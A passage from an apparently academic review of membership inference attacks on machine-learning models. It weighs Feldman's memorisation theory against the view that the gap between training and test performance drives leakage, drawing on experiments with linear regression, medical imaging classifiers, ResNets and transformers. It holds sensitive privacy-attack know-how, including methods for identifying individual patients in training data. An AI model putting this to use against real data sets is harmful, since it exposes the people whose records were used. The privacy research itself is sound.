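Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)^(n−1), so τ₁ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear exactly once. Failing to fit one such example adds τ₁ to the classifier's expected error on future data. Feldman considers 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the frequency of the i-th most common one is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation, and each one that the classifier does not fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its error. With ten classes, a classifier that does not fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best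 possible error of about 15%.

To measure how far a model depends on having seen a record, he defines a memorisation score:

mem(i) = P(correct on record i, with i in the training set) − P(correct on record i, with i left out)

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. One simple attack counts every correctly classified record as a member. Its true positive rate on record i is the chance that the network classifies the record correctly when it is in the training set, and its false positive rate is the same chance when it is not. The difference between these rates is the attack's membership advantage, which equals the memorisation score. An attacker who sees the network's output probabilities can do at least as well. Feldman also proved that the average score over the training set equals the expected accuracy gap, apart from a negligible difference.

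Capacity matters because fitting a label that the other records do not predict usually takes a more complex function, and a small or heavily regularised network cannot do this for every rare record. But Feldman's bound applies to any classifier that fits its one-off examples, however many parameters it has. Khalil and colleagues' small DenseNet learned nearly all of its training images, so it must have memorised many of the unusual ones too.

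Differentially private training offers some evidence for the theory, because it stops a network from memorising single labels. Feldman cites a 2017 experiment in which private training cut accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, from 92.8% to 82.7%, though the noise added during such training also lowers accuracy by itself. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, lists further supporting experiments on images and text, but warns that it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical data sets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorising rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of rare features.

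### Linear regression with more parameters than records

Tan and colleagues found a setting simple enough to calculate the effect of extra parameters exactly. Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of a record's features, with one parameter for each feature. They assume the following:

- Each record has D features, all independent draws from a standard normal distribution.
- The true outcome is a weighted sum of all D features plus normal noise with variance σ². The true weights are random and small, so that the sum has a variance of about 1.
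- The model uses only p of the features, and p is larger than the number of training records, n.
- With more parameters than records, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. The model takes the set with the smallest total size (the minimum-norm solution).
- The attacker knows the record's features, the population and the training method, and sees the model's prediction, but does not know the record's true outcome. An attacker who knew it could simply check whether the model's error was zero.

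The attack depends on how widely the predictions spread. For a member, the model reproduces the recorded outcome exactly, noise included, so its predictions vary as much as outcomes do. For a record with feature vector x₀, their variance is

σ₁² = σ² + ‖x₀‖²/D

This is about 1 + σ² for a typical record, and the number of parameters does not affect it. For a non-member the variance is

σ₀² = (n/p) × [1/D + (1 + σ² − p/D)/(p − n − 1)] × ‖x₀,ₚ‖²

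where x₀,ₚ is the part of the record that the model uses. If D is much larger than p, this comes to about (1 + σ²)/(p/n − 1) for a typical record, so it shrinks as the model gains parameters. The reason is geometric. The minimum-norm weights are a combination of the training records. In a space with far more dimensions than there are records, a new record is nearly perpendicular to all of them, and the model's prediction for it is close to zero.

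Both distributions are centred on zero. When non-member predictions are the narrower group, the best attack calls a record a member if its prediction lies far enough from zero in either direction. Putting a typical record through the formulas gives these values:

| Parameters per training record (p/n) | Spread of non-member predictions relative to member predictions | Membership advantage of the best attack |
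|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 11 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 101 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

With fewer than two parameters per record, predictions for non-members vary more than predictions for members, and adding parameters makes the two distributions more alike. At two, the distributions are the same and the attack does no better than random guessing. Tan and colleagues give little weight to the range below two because models in it predict poorly and practitioners rarely use them. Above two, the attack's advantage rises towards 1 as parameters are added.

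Tan and colleagues found that in a linear model with many spare parameters, a stronger ridge penalty makes the attack easier. This is surprising because ridge regression penalises large weights, much as weight decay does in neural networks, and earlier work had proposed penalties of this kind as a defence. The penalty reduces the spread of the predictions for members, but it also reduces the spread for non-members, by enough that the attacker can tell the two groups apart more easily. In their plot for 1,000 records and 10 million available features, increasing the penalty never lowered the attacker's advantage. In Khalil and colleagues' DenseNet, however, weight decay and dropout together lowered the attack AUC, so the ridge result does not carry over to every network.

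Removing parameters from the linear model protects members but reduces accuracy. Tan and colleagues found essentially the same trade-off when they kept every parameter and added random noise to the predictions for non-members.

They then simulated three richer models: regression on features that reflect a few hidden variables, reconstruction of a time series from its frequencies, and a network that passes its inputs through random nonlinear (ReLU) units and learns only the final layer. In all three, the advantage rose with the number of parameters once there were many more parameters than records. The network with random units matters most here because all its units use the same inputs, so adding units makes the model larger without giving it more information about each record. In the basic linear model, each extra parameter also gives the model one more feature of the record.

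These models are still far from trained image classifiers. They predict numbers instead of labels, no hidden layer is trained, and the attacker knows the exact distributions that a real attacker would have to estimate from reference models. Tan and colleagues hypothesized that the result extends to deep networks and left tests on large-scale image recognition to future work. In 2023 Tan and others showed that larger networks can leak less than smaller ones when training is regularized.

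### Seven medical data sets, patient by patient

Knolle and colleagues tested real classifiers on seven medical data sets and measured the risk to each patient instead of the average over all records.

| Data set | Records | Patients | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 | 14 chest findings |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 | 14 chest findings |
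| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin photographs | unknown | benign, malignant or no tumour |
| FairVision | 28,542 retinal images | 28,542 | seven eye-disease categories |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 | breast density |
| PTB-XL | 21,799 electrocardiograms | 18,869 | five heart categories |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency department records | 201,213 | admission to hospital |

For each data set they trained 200 target models, each a residual network with about 1.5 million parameters, on random halves of the patients. Every record was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from about 100. They rescaled each model's confidence with the logit function, as LiRA does, and computed an attack AUC for every single record:

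AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the means and variances are those of the models that did and did not train on the record. The half-hidden truck from the LiRA example, with averages of 6 and 2 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, would have an AUC of 0.96, and the clear truck would have 0.64. An AUC of 0.95 for a patient means that, 95% of the time, a model trained on the patient's record is more confident about it than a model that wasn't. A patient with several records gets the score of the most exposed one, because identifying one record is enough to show that the patient was in the data.

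To avoid overfitting, Knolle and colleagues used weight decay and cosine learning-rate schedules, augmented the images, and kept only the version of each network that did best on unseen data. The usual measure of attack success, which pools all the records for one target model, was close to the level expected from guessing. Yet in every data set a small group of patients was highly vulnerable to the attack. Some remained so even when the attacker had only basic facts about them, such as age, sex, main complaints and vital signs in the emergency data.

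They also attacked two chest X-ray models that anyone can download, using RMIA and a single public reference model trained on a different data set. The attack AUCs were 0.61 and 0.65. The test used 25,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals, with one hospital's images as the members and the other's as the non-members. Part of the attack's success may therefore reflect differences between the hospitals, though a real attacker could exploit those as well.

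The most exposed patients tended to be unusual ones, which fits Feldman's account. Among the 1% most vulnerable mammograms, findings suspicious of cancer were nearly 13 times as common as in the whole data set, although the models predicted only breast density and were trained without cancer labels. Extremely dense breasts were about 8.5 times as common. In the emergency data, patients with Medicaid insurance were more than twice as common in the top 1% as in the whole data set. Knolle and colleagues found a weak to moderate negative correlation between a group's size and its excess risk, so group size explains only part of these differences.

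A model can also store information that is more about the patient than about the individual record. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026), which builds on the audit, reports that training on a patient's past records shifts the model's predictions for that patient's later records, even after the patient's health has changed. A patient who contributed data could receive a wrong diagnosis years later, even without an attack.

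Knolle and colleagues then trained models with differential privacy on PTB-XL and EMBED. Stronger privacy (a smaller value of the parameter ε) lowered the risk for the exposed patients. The privacy guarantee also implies a maximum attack AUC, and most patients stayed below it. At the strong setting of ε = 1, some patients exceeded it because the guarantee covered one record at a time and many patients had contributed several. Applying the guarantee to each patient's whole set of records would deal with this. They did not vary network size on either data set, so the experiment does not show whether private training removes the extra exposure of a larger model.

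### Larger models on skin photographs and chest X-rays

To test the effect of capacity, Knolle and colleagues trained wide residual networks and vision transformers on Fitzpatrick 17k and CheXpert. Fitzpatrick 17k has no patient identifiers, so they counted each photograph as one patient. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts a picture into square patches, here of 16×16 pixels, and relates them to each other through attention instead of convolution. The last number in a transformer's name is the width of the picture in pixels.

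| Network | Parameters (millions) | Share of patients with attack AUC of 0.95 or more | Approximate number of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| WRN-40-4 | 8.9 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 or 2 |
| ViT-B/16-64 | 86 | 1 in 1,000 | 17 |
| ViT-B/16-128 | 86 | 1 in 10 | 1,650 |

The larger networks also made better diagnoses, improving markedly from WRN-40-4 to ViT-B/16-128. On CheXpert, which has more than 13 times as many images, exposure again rose with size but stayed lower throughout. The transformers diagnosed less well there than the wide residual networks, probably because their pretraining on ordinary photographs helps little with greyscale X-rays.

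Knolle and colleagues take these results as support for Feldman's theory and expect a trade-off between privacy and performance, especially for rare diseases. In the Technical University of Munich's press release on the study, *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), the team adds that the problem could become much more severe in the coming years without countermeasures.

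### What else changed between the networks

The table's largest jump in exposure, from 1 in 1,000 photographs to 1 in 10, is between two versions of the same transformer with almost the same number of parameters, which weakens the table as evidence about parameter counts. The network receives 16 patches at 64 pixels and 64 patches at 128 pixels. The 128-pixel version's only additional parameters mark the positions of the extra patches, and they make up less than 0.1% of the total. The hundredfold rise therefore came from larger pictures and better diagnoses. Larger pictures contain more detail that distinguishes one patient from another, and a network can use that detail without having more parameters.

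ViT-B/16-64 has about ten times as many parameters as WRN-40-4, but it also uses attention instead of convolution. ViT-B/16-128 differs further because it was pretrained on more than 14 million natural images. Only the two wide residual networks share a design and an image size. The larger has six times as many parameters as the smaller and had one or two highly exposed photographs, compared with none for the smaller, which is too few to establish a trend.

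Training settings may also have worked against the large networks. To save computation, Knolle and colleagues tuned the learning rate, weight decay and similar settings once for each data set and reused them for every network size. Weight decay that is strong enough for a network with 1.5 million parameters may be too weak for one with 86 million. Keeping the version that did best on unseen data reduces this problem but does not replace tuning each network separately.

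Better diagnosis could explain the Fitzpatrick results, since Feldman's theory predicts that a more accurate classifier has stored more rare cases. It does not explain the CheXpert results, where the transformers were more exposed but no more accurate. Those results are the audit's best support for the view that capacity itself raises the risk, because a larger network can store records without any gain in accuracy. However, overfitting could also explain them, since the comparison does not hold the gap between training and test performance constant.

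Experiments with image generators isolate the effect of size better. *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports tests on diffusion models, which learn to produce new pictures by removing noise. The models differed in width or depth but trained on 6,000 images under the same optimisation schedule. Wider or deeper models memorised earlier, and they memorised more throughout training. This supports the idea that capacity drives memorisation, but memorisation in a generator is not the same as success for a membership inference attack on a classifier.

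### Which pictures larger networks memorise

In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) measured Feldman's memorisation score for classifiers of many sizes. For each size, they trained networks on 400 random samples, each 70% of the training set, and for each picture compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. They used ResNets with 8 to 110 layers on CIFAR-100 and MobileNets of five sizes on ImageNet.

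On CIFAR-100 the average score rose up to ResNet-20 and then fell slightly. Up to that depth, accuracy improved faster on the training pictures than on the pictures left out. Deeper networks already classified almost every training picture correctly, so only their accuracy on the other pictures could still improve, and the gap between the two accuracies shrank. On ImageNet no MobileNet reached such high training accuracy, and the average score kept rising with network size.

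The averages hide a split. As the networks grew, more pictures had scores near 0 and more had scores near 1. Lukasik and colleagues write in their abstract that larger models memorise most examples less, but their own count of how the score of each CIFAR-100 picture changed between ResNet-8 and ResNet-110 does not bear this out:

| Path of the score as the network grows | Share of pictures, ignoring changes below 0.05 | Share of pictures, ignoring changes below 0.1 |
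|---|---|---|
| Roughly constant | 24.3% | 39.5% |
| Rises | 17.5% | 29.8% |
| Falls | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| Rises, then falls | 31.6% | 18.7% |
| Other | 12.1% | 1.6% |

Only 29% to 46% of pictures end on a downward path, including those whose score rises and then falls. The score keeps rising for 18% to 30%, and these pictures are often ambiguous or wrongly labelled, like a photograph in the sunflower class that also contains a bee. A better classifier that has not seen a mislabelled picture is more likely to give its true class, and so to disagree with the recorded label, whereas one that has seen the picture gives the recorded label. This difference grows as the classifier improves, so better generalisation can make these pictures easier to identify as members.

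This partly reconciles the falling average on CIFAR-100 with the rising exposure in the medical data. The share of patients with an AUC of at least 0.95 counts only the most exposed, and Lukasik and colleagues found that the most strongly memorised group grows with network size even where average memorisation falls. Mislabelled records may matter in medicine too, since software extracted the CheXpert labels from radiologists' written reports. But Knolle and colleagues found that overall attack success also rose with size. They stopped training when performance on unseen data was best, and a likely reason for the rise is that their networks, like the MobileNets on ImageNet, had not yet fitted every training record.

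The size ranges in the two studies also barely overlap. The standard ResNet-110 for CIFAR images has about 1.7 million parameters, roughly as many as the smallest network in the medical comparison. The memorisation score depends only on whether an answer is right or wrong, so it does not reflect the differences in confidence that LiRA uses.

Substitutes for the score that take less computation can hide the pattern. Lukasik and colleagues tested one that averages a network's confidence in the correct label over the course of training. Earlier work had found that this average correlates closely with how well networks classify a picture they have not trained on. The averages form a single cluster at every network size and do not show the growing group of strongly memorised pictures.

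### Language models

Recent evidence on size in language models is less direct, because much of it concerns memorised text rather than membership inference. Knolle and colleagues cite four earlier studies that they say report more successful attacks on larger and better models. Three of these concern language models, including a 2025 study that extracted training text from production systems. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that certain training texts are easy to memorise, and that models of different sizes, trained from different random starting points, memorise the same ones. These texts are repetitive enough to compress well and easy for a baseline model to predict, so they are almost the opposite of Feldman's rare examples. A larger language model may memorise more text, but size seems to matter little for these easy texts. Neither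 line of work shows how membership leakage changes when only model size changes.

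## The view that the gap between training and test performance is the cause

Knolle and colleagues' larger networks exposed more patients, but the gap between training and test performance may have changed along with the size. Some researchers think that having many parameters is risky only because it often makes a network perform much better on its training records than on new ones. If they are right, a large network with a small gap should leak little. This view goes back to a theorem that Yeom and colleagues published in 2017. Later evidence supports it fairly well for the average record, but much less well for the records that an attacker can identify with near certainty.

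### The theorem and the gap attack

Yeom and colleagues considered models whose loss on any record lies between 0 and a maximum B. They defined a model's generalisation error R as its average loss on new records minus its average loss on training records, averaged over possible training sets. Their attacker computes the model's loss ℓ on a record, then answers "non-member" with probability ℓ/B and "member" otherwise. They proved that this attacker's membership advantage is exactly R/B.

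The proof is short:

1. Membership advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. This equals the chance that the attacker answers "non-member" for a non-member, minus the chance of the same answer for a member.
2. The first chance is the average of ℓ/B over new records, and the second is the average of ℓ/B over training records.
3. The difference between the two averages is R/B.

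For a classifier, the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. B is then 1, R is the accuracy gap, and the attacker no longer needs to randomise: a record counts as a member if the model classifies it correctly. This attacker is right about members as often as the model is right about its training data (a_train), and right about non-members as often as the model is wrong about new data (1 − a_test). With equal numbers of each, the balanced accuracy is

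(a_train + 1 − a_test) / 2 = 1/2 + (a_train − a_test) / 2

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) uses the name "gap attack" for guessing that an example is a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2020) calls the same method the baseline attack. Both compare other attacks against it because it needs only one query and the predicted label. *Quantifying Membership Inference Vulnerability via Generalization Gap and Other Model Metrics* (2020) proves that an attacker who knows nothing else about the model cannot do better when members and non-members are equally common. When one candidate in ten is a member, an attacker who always answers "non-member" is right 90% of the time, which is usually better than the gap attack.

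Any network with a 30-point accuracy gap gives an attacker an advantage of at least 0.30, whatever its size or design. The gap does not set a maximum, because an attacker who sees the network's confidence may learn more.

Yeom and colleagues used a rigged training algorithm to prove that a network with almost no gap between training and test performance can still let an attacker identify every record in its training set. For each training record, the algorithm uses a secret key to generate an extra record with random-looking content and a random label, and it trains the network on both. An attacker who has the key can regenerate the extra record for a candidate and check whether the network returns the expected label. With three keys, the attacker can make three checks, and a ten-class network that never trained on the extra records would pass all three by chance about once in a thousand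 attempts.

They tried this on small CNNs modelled on VGG. When the first layers had at least 16 filters, the membership advantage was at least 0.9 on all three data sets. On one of these, the MNIST set of handwritten digits, the gap between training and test accuracy never exceeded 5 percentage points. The rigged training reduced accuracy by 1.4 to 4.7 points. Narrower networks leaked much less, so the attack needs a network with enough capacity. Ordinary training does not plant such records in the network, so the experiment shows only that a small gap does not guarantee privacy.

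Their evidence on honestly trained CNNs has a different weakness. They varied the gap by varying the number of filters in the first layers from 1 to 128, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the gap from the effect of size. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), which introduced attacks with reference models, had already plotted attack precision against the accuracy gap for each class. The two were related, but loosely enough that the researchers thought the model's structure must matter too.

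### The gap attack on five networks

The accuracy of the gap attack shows how much of the leakage measured in Chen and colleagues' networks the accuracy gap accounts for. Their 4-layer CNN has a gap of 16.24 points, so the attack would be right 50 + 16.24/2 = 58.1% of the time.

| Network | Accuracy gap (points) | Balanced accuracy of the gap attack | Balanced accuracy of the modified-entropy attack |
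|---|---|---|---|
| 4-layer CNN | 16.24 | 58.1% | 65.2% |
| VGG-11 | 38.04 | 69.0% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 37.64 | 68.8% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 39.11 | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 38.04 | 69.0% | 82.3% |

The gap attack would be 10.7 points more accurate on ResNet-18 than on the 4-layer CNN, and the measured difference is 16.8 points. The gap between training and test accuracy thus accounts for nearly two thirds of the measured difference. The share is similar for Khalil and colleagues' two networks. Their ResNet-18 had a membership advantage 6.2 points higher than their DenseNet's and an accuracy gap 4.4 points larger, which is about 70% of the difference in advantage.

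The rest of the signal comes from how confident the networks are. The gap attack counts every correctly classified picture as a member, including the 62% of non-members that ResNet-18 gets right. An attacker who identifies 95% of the members and reaches 82% balanced accuracy must reject 69% of the non-members. The network misclassifies only 38% of them, so the attacker must also reject about half of the non-members that the network classifies correctly. The attacker can do this because the network is often less confident about new pictures than about training pictures, even when it classifies the new ones correctly. Its average loss on training pictures is 0.005, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.995 for the correct label.

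*Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble* (2021) found that attacks on single networks could barely beat the gap attack, because the networks gave similar outputs for members and non-members when correct and incorrect predictions were considered separately. Attacks on ensembles, which combine the outputs of several networks, did much better than the gap attack. How far an attack can outperform the gap attack therefore depends on the model and how it was trained.

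A realistic attacker cannot use most of the extra signal from the 4-layer CNN. With thresholds set on reference models, the modified-entropy attack beats the gap attack by only 2 points on that network, compared with 11 on ResNet-18.

### Changing the gap in one network

If the gap matters more than network size, leakage should change with the gap even when the network stays the same. Chen and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18 by attacking it at different points in its 200 training passes through CIFAR-100, and by training it on data with some labels replaced by random wrong ones.

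| ResNet-18 after | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) | Loss gap | Balanced accuracy of the gap attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 passes | 54.0% | 44.8% | 9.1 | 0.52 | 54.6% |
| 40 passes | 64.0% | 48.1% | 15.9 | 0.86 | 58.0% |
| 100 passes | 71.4% | 48.7% | 22.7 | 1.26 | 61.3% |
| 110 passes | 99.0% | 61.6% | 37.4 | 1.64 | 68.7% |
| 200 passes | 99.98% | 62.3% | 37.6 | 1.68 | 68.8% |
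| 200 passes, 10% wrong labels | 99.96% | 49.5% | 50.5 | 2.76 | 75.3% |
| 200 passes, 30% wrong labels | 99.95% | 28.6% | 71.4 | 4.32 | 85.7% |
| 200 passes, 50% wrong labels | 99.95% | 14.0% | 86.0 | 5.36 | 93.0% |

In both series, attack accuracy rose with the gap. With 10% wrong labels, the accuracy of the modified-entropy attack rose from 82.0% to 87.5%, close to the 6-point rise that the gap attack would give. Every row has the same number of parameters, so network size cannot explain these differences.

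Capacity still matters, because a small network could not fit so many wrong labels. Wrong labels widen the gap, and they also add the kind of record that is easiest to identify.

At a 0.1% false positive rate, the wrong labels made almost no difference to the attacks. The modified-entropy attack identified 8.9% of members with clean labels and 9.2% with 10% wrong labels, while RMIA fell from 9.4% to 7.2%. These rates probably depend on about five non-members, as in the comparison of architectures, so the changes may be noise. Still, the accuracy gap grew by 13 points without a clear rise in the number of members an attacker could identify with confidence.

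The training series also shows why it is hard to separate the gap from test accuracy as possible causes of leakage. Between passes 100 and 110, the network's accuracy rose from 71% to 99% on the training pictures and from 49% to 62% on the test pictures. The gap grew much larger as test accuracy rose, so a plot of leakage against either would slope upwards.

### Large networks with small gaps

A large network with a small gap is a better test of the two views. Training from scratch on CIFAR-100 rarely produces one, but starting from a network already trained on ImageNet does. Chen and colleagues did this with ResNet-50 and with Swin-T, a transformer of about 28 million parameters that applies attention within small windows of the picture. The members in these tests are the CIFAR-100 pictures, not the ImageNet ones.

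| Network | Starting point | Test accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) | Loss gap | Modified-entropy attack | Quantile attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-layer CNN | from scratch | 47.8% | 16.2 | 0.90 | 65.2% | 62.3% |
| Swin-T | ImageNet | 85.3% | 13.6 | 0.64 | 67.9% | 65.2% |
| ResNet-50 | from scratch | 61.9% | 38.0 | 1.85 | 82.3% | 81.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.5% | 18.5 | 0.25 | 58.2% | 72.6% |

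The modified-entropy attack was about as accurate on Swin-T as on the 4-layer CNN, although Swin-T has far more parameters and nearly twice the test accuracy. It was 14 points less accurate on Swin-T than on ResNet-18. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that having more parameters in itself makes a network more vulnerable, but they are what one would expect if the gap between training and test performance is the cause.

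The two ResNet-50s are an even closer comparison, because only the starting point and the training differ. Fine-tuning halved the accuracy gap, and the modified-entropy attack fell from 82.3% to 58.2%. The gap attack should reach 59.3% on the fine-tuned network, slightly more than the modified-entropy attack, so the two figures probably come from different samples of pictures. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller learning rates and gradients of fine-tuning, which leave weaker traces of each picture. These may also have narrowed the accuracy gap, in which case the smaller gap would not be the reason for the drop.

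The quantile attack, which Bertran and colleagues introduced, compares a picture's score with the scores of similar non-members. On the fine-tuned ResNet-50 it was right 72.6% of the time, 13 points more than the gap attack. RMIA, which also compares a record with others, reached 65.9%. The other attacks did little or no better than the gap attack, and several were no better than guessing. An auditor who relied on the accuracy gap or the modified-entropy attack would have considerably underestimated the leakage. The pattern was the same but weaker on CIFAR-10, where the modified-entropy attack reached 51.2% and the quantile attack reached 58.7%.

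### Accuracy gap or loss gap

Researchers who use the gap to predict how well an attack will work have to choose between the loss gap and the accuracy gap, which can rank networks differently. In Chen and colleagues' results, the fine-tuned ResNet-50 was the network least exposed to the modified-entropy attack. It had the smallest loss gap, but its accuracy gap was larger than those of the 4-layer CNN and Swin-T. Both gaps were larger for the 4-layer CNN than for Swin-T, although the attack did slightly better on Swin-T.

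Chen and colleagues report both the accuracy gap and the loss gap for twelve combinations of data, network and training. Across these, the two gaps predict the accuracy of the modified-entropy attack about equally well, with correlations of 0.92 for the accuracy gap and 0.89 for the loss gap. These correlations cover only one attack and its average success, and five of the twelve combinations are variants of ResNet-18.

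The loss gap fails most clearly to explain the attack's success on a ResNet-18 that Chen and colleagues trained with DP-SGD, a differentially private training method. This network had a larger loss gap than the normally trained one (1.87 compared with 1.68), but the attack was right less often (70.3% of the time compared with 82.0%). The accuracy gap did fall along with the attack's success rate, from 37.6 to 28.0 points.

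One reason for such failures is that cross-entropy has no maximum. Yeom and colleagues' theorem requires a bounded loss, so it covers the accuracy gap but gives no guarantee for the cross-entropy gap. A network that gives the correct label a probability of one in a billion has a loss of 20.7 on that picture. If it does this for 5% of the test pictures, it adds about 1 to the loss gap, as much as if the loss were 1 higher on every test picture. But an attacker learns little more from an extremely wrong prediction than from an ordinary wrong one, because either is enough to mark the picture as a likely non-member.

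The accuracy gap does not take confidence into account. When Khalil and colleagues trained their DenseNet with label smoothing, its accuracy gap rose only from 12.1 to 13.5 points, but its membership advantage rose from 0.22 to 0.37, nearly three times what the gap attack could achieve. The model's outputs for members may cluster around the softened target probabilities in a way that its outputs for non-members do not.

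### Equal gaps and a hundredfold difference

The main objection to the gap view comes from Carlini and colleagues. They trained CNNs with 16, 32 or 64 filters and Wide ResNets of width 1, 2 or 10 on CIFAR-10, varying the optimiser and the data augmentation. For each network they plotted the accuracy gap against the share of members that LiRA identified at a 0.1% false positive rate. This share was generally higher for networks with larger gaps, but it differed by a factor of 100 between some networks with identical gaps.

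They then plotted the same attack results against test accuracy and found that more accurate networks clearly tended to be more exposed. Within both families, the larger networks also leaked more. The trend with accuracy in these networks is the opposite of what the gap view implies, which is that a better classifier is safer if the improvement comes from doing better on new pictures.

The size of the gap also did not reliably rank data sets by how easy their networks were to attack. Carlini and colleagues' networks for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CIFAR-100 all classified every training picture correctly, and their test accuracy was 90%, 65% and 60%, respectively. LiRA's AUC rose with the gap. At low false positive rates, however, the CIFAR-10 networks were easier to attack than the ImageNet ones, even though their gap was 10 points and the ImageNet gap was 35.

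Defenders of this view can reply that the gap is an average and was never meant to describe the worst cases. Feldman showed that the accuracy gap equals the average memorisation score. Suppose two networks each have 10,000 members and a gap of 10 points. The first has memorised 1,000 pictures completely and no others, while the second has a memorisation score of 0.1 for every picture. The gap attack is right 55% of the time on both. But an attacker with good reference models can identify about 1,000 members of the first network almost without error. In the second, a correct answer is only slightly more likely for a member than for a non-member, so the attacker can never be sure who is a member.

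In real data sets, some records can be highly exposed even when the gap between training and test performance is small. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual pictures to the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set and measured how much the confidence on each picture differed between models trained with and without it. Correctly labelled ImageNet pictures were a little easier to identify as training data than ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, and CIFAR-10 test pictures with random labels were much easier. The added pictures make up only 2% of the training set, so they have little effect on the gap, however exposed they are. Khalil and colleagues found that similar records were at risk in networks that were not overfitted. The most exposed training records were far from the centre of their class in the network's internal features, often because they were noisy or hard to classify.

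For linear regression, researchers can calculate a gap for each record. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) finds that the gap is largest for records that have unusual features and are hard to predict, and that it shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of training records n grows. The gap view therefore survives the objection when applied to individual records, but it no longer offers the single number, readable by anyone from a training log, that made it attractive.

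### Tests of the gap since 2025

*Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban, 2026), a direct reply to Carlini and colleagues, reports LiRA attacks on more than 1,000 models. All had the same architecture and training set and differed only in how they were trained. The share of members identified at a 0.1% false positive rate rose clearly with the gap between training and test accuracy. This share varied by up to a factor of 10 among models with the same gap, compared with up to a factor of 100 among models with the same test accuracy. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that the gap is a better predictor than test accuracy.

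They suspect that Carlini and colleagues saw a weaker relationship because their models had trained on different pictures, some easier to identify than others. Differences between large random samples of CIFAR-10 seem too small to explain much of a hundredfold range. Architecture is a more likely reason, since Carlini and colleagues mixed small CNNs with Wide ResNets. If so, the gap is a reasonable guide for comparing versions of one network but is less reliable for choosing between networks.

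Rahmani and colleagues also found that among models with the same gap, the more accurate ones were more vulnerable to privacy attacks. This partly reconciles the two studies, because at a fixed gap, higher test accuracy means higher training accuracy. A network with 64% training and 48% test accuracy has the same 16-point gap as one with 100% and 84%, but only the second has fitted all of its unusual and mislabelled training images.

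Their own early-stopping experiment shows how much this matters. They saved one ResNet-18 at six points in its training and attacked each version.

| Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75.9% | 67.4% | 8.5 | 0.1% |
| 86.0% | 68.3% | 17.7 | 0.16% |
| 93.6% | 72.3% | 21.3 | 4.6% |
| 97.4% | 73.2% | 24.2 | 8.3% |
| 99.8% | 75.7% | 24.1 | 14.6% |
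| 100% | 76.8% | 23.2 | 18.3% |

Rahmani and colleagues take this as evidence that a larger gap makes a model easier to attack, and the first four rows support that view. But in the last three rows, the gap shrinks slightly while the share of identified members more than doubles. The second row also counts against the view, because a 17.7-point gap gives the gap attack an advantage of 0.18, yet LiRA identifies hardly more members than guessing would. Leakage at a low false positive rate appears only when the network starts to fit the last few per cent of its training pictures.

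Data augmentation produced similar exceptions. A ResNet-18 trained without it had a gap of 23.5 points, and LiRA identified 19.6% of its members. One trained with mirrored pictures had a larger gap, 26.2 points, but LiRA identified only 4.5%. The smallest gap, 5.8 points, did coincide with the lowest rate, 0.18%, in a network trained with every kind of augmentation tested.

*Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* measures how well the gap predicts leakage across architectures. It covers nine convolutional networks trained on four data sets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and an ImageNet-pretrained vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The networks range from 270,000 to 86 million parameters and include MobileNetV2, VGG-11, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. The paper runs LiRA with 64 reference models on each network, then tests how well measures that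 need less computation predict LiRA's true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate. It reports this as R², the share of the variation that a straight-line fit explains.

| Predictor | R² | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | 0.68 | 8.6 |
| AUC of the loss-threshold attack | 0.80 | 6.8 |
| RMIA with two reference models | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| Share of non-members that the loss-threshold attack identifies at a 0.1% error rate | 0.94 | 3.6 |

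The accuracy gap explains about two thirds of the variation. The best predictor needs only the network's losses on its training and test data. The auditor sets a loss threshold that only one member in a thousand exceeds, and counts the non-members above it.

The number of confident non-members predicts how many members an attacker can identify, because both depend on pictures that the network finds hard. These pictures have a high loss if they were not in the training data, so they form a long tail of high losses among non-members. Members have no such tail because training has lowered the loss on their hard pictures, which are the ones that LiRA identifies. The number of non-members in the tail is therefore an estimate of the number of members that training has moved out of it. An average difference between the two groups could come from either a long tail or a small shift in every record.

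The authors derive this from Gaussian process regression, a method that returns a mean μ and a variance σ² for every prediction. For a record with true value y, the logarithm of LiRA's ratio is

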